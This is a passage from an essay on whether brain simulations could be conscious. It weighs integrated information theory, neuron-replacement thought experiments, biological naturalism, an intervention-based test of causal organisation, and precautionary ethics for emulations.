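2. Other memory units hold the program, which lists the state that follows each possible state.
3. A selector circuit uses the current state to find the next one in the program.
4. A clock lets the new state into the four memory units. One simulated step takes eight updates of the computer.

The computer's four memory units go through exactly the same states as the network. But the network is a single complex with a high Φ for its size, while the computer as a whole has a φ of zero and divides into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6.

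The team then simulated a different four-unit network on the same computer. The two networks had very different causal structures, but the computer's own causal structure hardly changed. If IIT is right, what the computer experiences depends very little on what it simulates.

Marshall and colleagues report that their conclusion about the computer does not come from analyzing it in too much detail. IIT allows a theorist to treat a group of small parts as one larger unit, as long as the larger units have more integrated causal power, so all the circuits that handle P might count as one unit. But they found that the computer's genuine larger units do not match the simulated ones, and that all the signals still have to pass through a few bottlenecks.

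The result convincingly shows what IIT implies, because the calculation covers the entire computer. Applying it to a supercomputer is an extrapolation, since nobody has calculated Φ for a real processor. But Marshall and colleagues point out that the design can grow to simulate any network while keeping the features that break it up, which is a good reason to expect the same answer.

One objection to IIT is that it implies the two-unit pair above is very slightly conscious, a kind of consequence that Tononi and Koch accept. Another is the "unfolding argument", which starts from the fact that a network without loops can imitate one with loops for a limited time. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), which presents an earlier version of IIT, gives an example of two such networks that behave identically over four time steps. According to the theory, the one with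 loops is conscious and the other is not. Critics object that if two systems give the same answers in every experiment, no experiment could show that IIT is right about the difference. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, replies that the critics ignore first-person experience. Healthy adults can check a theory's predictions against what they experience, and a theory that passes can then guide judgements about other systems. That is a reasonable way to do science, but it means that the evidence for what IIT implies about computers will always be indirect.

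### The same simulation on different hardware

IIT's supporters do not think that consciousness requires biology. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very like a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as a person. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of a nervous system, might come close to such a structure. Some give each neuron its own physical circuit and let the circuits signal one another directly. These chips would lack the bottlenecks that broke up the 117-unit computer.

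According to *The Problem with Phi*, Tononi and Koch have claimed that a neuromorphic device with connections and dynamics like the brain's would be conscious, whereas an equally capable brain emulation on an ordinary computer would not. On their view, the same model of the cortex could run on both machines and produce the same spikes, but only the neuromorphic device would have experiences.

Nobody has yet shown that a neuromorphic chip would pass IIT's test for consciousness. Marshall and colleagues propose to model one, possibly the existing BrainScaleS system, and calculate its causal structure while it simulates a small network. They think the chip might have little causal power over itself, a rich causal structure unrelated to the simulated network, or a rich structure that matches it. SpiNNaker is another large neuromorphic machine, but it consists of ordinary small processors that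 each simulate many neurons, so a supporter of IIT should expect it to break up into smaller systems much as a supercomputer does.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Computational functionalists imagine taking someone who is certainly conscious and gradually replacing their neurons with electronic ones that respond to every input in the same way. Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, traces this argument to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought the person's experience would stay the same.

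In 1995, the philosopher David Chalmers developed the idea of replacing a person's neurons one by one with electronic ones. If the person had no experience once all the neurons were electronic, that experience must have either stopped suddenly or faded along the way. If it stopped suddenly, replacing one neuron among billions took the person from full experience to none, which seems incredible. If it faded, at some point the person saw a bright red shirt as the faintest pink. But because the electronic neurons send the same signals as the old ones, the person would still say, and believe, that the shirt was bright red. Chalmers finds it very hard to accept that an attentive, rational person could be so wrong about their own experience.

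In another version, surgeons install an electronic copy of part of the visual system beside the original, with a switch between them. If the copy produced different experiences, flicking the switch could make a red shirt look blue and then red again. The person would not notice, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals either way. Chalmers concludes that two systems with the same functional organisation, described in enough detail, have the same experiences.

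The philosopher John Searle disagreed. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he imagined a patient whose experience shrinks while their voice, no longer under their control, keeps saying that everything looks fine. But this patient has new thoughts, such as horror at going blind, even though the brain's signalling has not changed. Searle would need to explain where those thoughts take place.

Supporters of IIT can instead reject the step in Chalmers's argument that rules out a sudden end to experience. They already accept other sudden changes in consciousness. As surgeons cut the connections between a person's hemispheres, Tononi and Koch expect one consciousness to become two when the whole brain's integrated information falls below that of each hemisphere. If experience can divide at a precise point, it could also end at one. This answers Chalmers's argument, but it implies that the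 person in his thought experiment would lose all experience without being able to notice or report it. That is a problem for IIT, because its method relies on people's knowledge of what they experience.

Özkural takes the middle position that a brain simulation probably has some experience, organised similarly to the original's but with a different "texture" because a computer is physically different from a brain. The simulation would insist that nothing had changed, because its memories of earlier experiences would have the new texture too. If this is possible, even a sincere report from a simulated person would not settle the question.

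The replacement argument has two gaps when applied to a simulated cortex. First, it ends with a brain made of separate electronic neurons, which is closer to a neuromorphic device than to a program on a supercomputer. Second, it shows only that replacement preserves whatever experience was there at the start. If a slab of living cortex in a dish has no experience, there would be none to preserve by replacing its neurons, even perfectly.

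### When a simulation has the right causal structure

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, accept that describing a brain is not enough to make one. A film of a brain is not conscious, and neither is a rock whose states someone has matched to the states of a mind. But they argue that calling something a simulation does not tell us whether it has the causal organisation that matters. It is a simulation because an observer interprets some numbers as voltages, but the machine has its causal organisation whether or not anyone interprets it.

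Their test is to intervene. A system has the same organisation as a brain if its internal states correspond to the brain's states and if changing any of them has the corresponding effects, including on other internal states. They illustrate this with two variables, $x$ and $y$, and an input $u$, each of which is 0 or 1:

$$x_{t+1} = y_t \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t \oplus u_t$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two terms differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose $x$ starts at 1, $y$ starts at 0, and the input stays at 0. The output, which is $x$, is then 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. If someone changes $y$ to 1 at the start, the output becomes 1, 1, 1, 1.

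A computer that stores $x$ and $y$ in two memory cells and updates them by these rules passes the test, because changing the second cell has the right effect. A giant table that lists the correct output for every history of inputs fails, because it has no cell that does the job of $y$. A network without loops can also give the right outputs for a limited time, but it fails because it has a separate part for $y$ at every step instead of a single part that persists. Kanai and Ma therefore agree with IIT's supporters that behaviour alone is not enough for consciousness.

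Supporters of IIT take a computer's hardware components as its basic units. Kanai and Ma reply that this is itself an outsider's choice, and that the system's own organisation might be clearer in terms of combinations of components. They also question the postulate that only the most integrated level has experience. If a system can be conscious at more than one level, a simulated brain could have experiences regardless of what its transistors have. They do not claim to have disproved the postulate, but IIT's argument about simulation depends heavily on it.

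The extra spike that Nolte's team added to the 2015 column illustrates the test. It changed the activity of the whole column because the stored values control one another in roughly the pattern that the measured connections specify, whereas the parts of a description or film don't control one another.

Kanai and Ma state their conclusion as a theorem: if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, any system with the same organisation has the same consciousness. They admit that the theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions, and they leave open which level of detail matters. If only spikes matter, a network of point neurons might be enough, but if the behaviour of single ion channels matters, the Blue Brain models are too coarse. The argument does not show that any simulation is conscious, but it does show that a critic who says one isn't has to name something it lacks,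 because being a simulation is not in itself a reason.

### What living tissue might add

Searle's best-known argument is the Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces perfect answers by following written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. Searle concluded that following rules is not enough for understanding. In the same 1980 article, he considered a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaced the computer with a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes whose connections match those in the brain, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand anything. He wrote that a simulation copies only the formal pattern of the brain's firing, not its power to cause mental states. He compared it to a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet, and critics have repeated the comparison ever since.

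The rainstorm is a weak comparison because simulating some processes does reproduce them. A simulated pocket calculator, for example, really adds. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition, so the comparison cannot settle the question. Searle's deeper claim is that brains have a causal power that programs lack, but he did not identify this power, so nobody can check whether a given machine has it.

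In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China doing the work of a brain, with each person playing the part of one neuron and communicating by radio. He doubted that the whole arrangement would have any experience. More recently he has distinguished the role a mechanism plays in the brain from the biological mechanism that plays it, and has suggested that consciousness may depend on the biological mechanism. One candidate is the way neurons combine electrical and chemical signals, although Block does not claim to know that chemistry is essential.

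Anil Seth makes the most developed argument that life matters to consciousness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* attributes to him "biological naturalism", the view that consciousness requires a living substrate. His *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* builds on his account of the brain as an organ that predicts and regulates the body. Seth argues that what brain tissue does can't be cleanly separated from what it is, whereas a computer program can run on many machines. A neuron must keep itself alive while it signals, and its signalling is closely linked to its use of energy. He also doubts Chalmers's thought experiment for this reason. If neurons fire partly to deal with the by-products of their own metabolism, a perfect electronic replacement would need a metabolism too.

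Kanai and Ma accept that such biological features may matter, but ask what each one contributes. The detailed models already represent several of these features.

| Feature of living cortex | What the detailed models contain |
|---|---|
| Electric currents through membranes | equations for voltages and conductances |
| Chemical signals at synapses | random release from vesicles and a changing conductance, but no molecules |
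| Neuromodulators | effects or fibres that the experimenters switch on |
| Electric fields around neurons | values that researchers calculate for comparison with electrodes, without any effect on the neurons |
| Use and supply of energy | nothing in the standard models, but equations in the 2025 metabolic model |
| Repair and replacement of the cell's own parts | nothing |

A functionalist would treat the empty entries as reasons to improve the model. If metabolism changes how neurons fire, the modellers can add equations for it, as one Blue Brain team did. Searle's objection would apply equally to a complete table, since every entry on the right would still be a calculation. Seth's view also seems to require the real process. In the metabolic model, a simulated neuron falters when it runs out of energy, but the computer is in no danger and its chips use electricity much as before.

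The 2026 paper *Can artificial systems become conscious?* accepts that a simulation might lack some properties of real bodily regulation, but points out that a physical difference alone does not prove that biology is necessary for consciousness. This seems right. Everything known to be conscious is alive, which gives Seth's view some support. But it also has a nervous system with a particular organisation, and no one has been able to examine a conscious being that has only one of the two. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, treat claims about biological material as restrictions on what can carry out the functions that other theories describe. On that reading, someone can accept most of a functionalist theory and still deny that silicon could satisfy it.

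### Slow runs, shared processors and recordings

Real simulations have three features that make these disagreements more concrete. First, they are usually slow. The two-area cortical model takes more than seven hours to compute five seconds of activity, which makes it at least 5,000 times slower than a brain. Each simulated step of 0.025 milliseconds takes about an eighth of a second to compute.

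For a functionalist, the simulation's slowness need not matter. Everything in the simulation slows down together, including its input, so nothing inside it could reveal the delay. If it had experiences, it would have five seconds' worth over a working day. Slowness would become a problem only if someone connected the simulation to a real body, because the cortex would react too slowly to control it. The speed of the simulated neurons is also irrelevant under IIT, because the theory looks at the computer's circuits, which Tononi and Koch expect to have the most causal power at the speed of the computer's clock.

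Seth gives time more importance. In a computation only the order of the steps matters, and the gap between two steps could be a microsecond or a million years. A living neuron can't pause between steps, because its membrane leaks, its chemicals spread, and it dies if it stops using energy. This difference between a neuron and its simulation is real, but it counts against the simulation only if consciousness depends on the physical process itself. That is already Seth's position, so the difference illustrates it but isn't a separate argument for it.

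Researchers can also stop a simulation completely and later continue it in two different ways, as Nolte's team did. Kanai and Ma argue that two machines with the right organisation would contain two conscious processes, just as two similar brains do. They think pausing and copying raise puzzles about continuity and identity but are not evidence that a simulation lacks consciousness.

Each processor core also simulates many neurons. The two-area model has about 400,000 neurons and ran on 1,000 cores, so each core had to update about 400 neurons one after another. When two neurons on the same core fire together in the simulation, the core's circuits update one, store the result and then update the other.

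Chalmers's argument extends to this case. Engineers could take a brain made of electronic neurons and replace two of them with one faster chip that does both jobs in turn. The rest of the brain would receive the same signals at the same times, so the person would notice nothing. The engineers could repeat this until a single processor did the work of every neuron. A functionalist will say that the person's experience survives, since the memory still holds a separate state for each neuron and those states still affect one another in the same way. A supporter of IIT will say that it disappears at some point in the process, because parts that once influenced each other directly now do so only through a shared processor. This is probably the clearest case of disagreement between them. Neither a test of behaviour nor the person in the experiment could settle it.

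Finally, researchers can record a simulation and play it back. On a screen, a recording of the column's spikes looks exactly like the original run, but no neuron in it affects any other. In Kanai and Ma's example, a recording of the output would keep showing 1, 0, 1, 0 even if someone tried to change $y$. They conclude that a recording lacks the organisation consciousness would need. Hardly anyone thinks a recording would be conscious, though their reasons differ. Searle and Seth would deny that even the original run was conscious, and according to IIT, the same chips should yield much the same tiny complexes whether they calculate spikes or read them from a file.

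Rerunning a simulation is different from playing back a recording of it. With the same starting state and the same random numbers, the simulated column produces the same spikes again, but the computer calculates each one afresh, so an extra spike would still change what followed. On a functionalist view, the rerun would repeat the experience, if there was one.

An intermediate case is also possible. Nolte's team computed each neuron's voltage in full but took its neighbours' spikes from a recording of a different run. If a run were instead repeated using its own recorded spikes, every neuron would receive the same signals and behave exactly as before, with all its channels opening and closing at the same times. But no neuron would influence any other, because the spikes it produced would not be passed on.

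This case is harder to judge than an ordinary recording. Anyone who thinks consciousness depends on the activity of neurons has to say that nothing relevant has changed. Under recurrent processing theory, a great deal has changed, because the feedback loops no longer exist. The system also fails Kanai and Ma's test, because adding a spike to one neuron would have no effect on the others. That result seems right for a system whose neurons are supposed to form one mind. But it means that two runs with identical voltages in every branch of every neuron could differ in whether they are conscious, which some people will find as hard to believe as anything in IIT.

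### Acting without an answer

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, had written a technical plan for emulating whole brains. His *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014) proposes that, while these disputes remain open, people should assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. They could do this without believing that the emulation is conscious. Sandberg thought it better to be needlessly kind to a program than to be cruel to a creature that can suffer. An emulated mouse would get the same protection as a laboratory mouse, and committees that review animal experiments could apply their existing rules.

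The rule works less well for a simulated fragment of cortex, because it depends on knowing what the original is. If the original of a simulated column is a rat, the rule gives the column the interests of a whole rat, although it simulates only a tiny part of the rat's brain. If the original is an isolated slab of rat cortex, the rule probably gives the column no protection. Researchers routinely keep slices of cortex alive in dishes, and the ethical rules they follow protect the rat that the slices came from rather than the slices themselves.

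Even an isolated slab of living cortex is not a good match for a simulated column, because modellers can prevent the slow waves and near silence seen in isolated tissue. What is known about such tissue is therefore a poor guide to the simulated column. The Blue Brain models also average data from many animals, so they do not reproduce any individual animal's cortex.

It is also unclear what good treatment would mean. For an emulated mouse, researchers could avoid whatever would hurt a real one, and Sandberg pointed out that they might be able to block its pain directly. But nobody knows what would be good or bad for a piece of touch cortex with no known way to feel pain. Bursts of activity like those in an epileptic seizure might be bad for it, or it might not be conscious during them. Stopping a run early could prevent either good or bad experiences.

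A fixed rule could also be burdensome. Researchers often run these models many times in a single study. If each run might contain a conscious subject, much ordinary neuroscience would need ethical review, perhaps even simulations of a few hundred cells. The rule therefore needs a lower limit, and Sandberg's principle does not provide one for parts of a brain. Birch's brainstem rule does set a limit, but he designed it for living tissue.

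It makes sense to base the degree of caution about a simulated fragment on whether, under a serious theory, the fragment itself could realistically have experiences. Someone who accepts recurrent processing theory and computational functionalism has some reason to be careful with the two-area model. Under integrated information theory, there is almost no reason for caution while the model runs on an ordinary supercomputer, but that would have to be reconsidered if researchers moved it to a neuromorphic chip.
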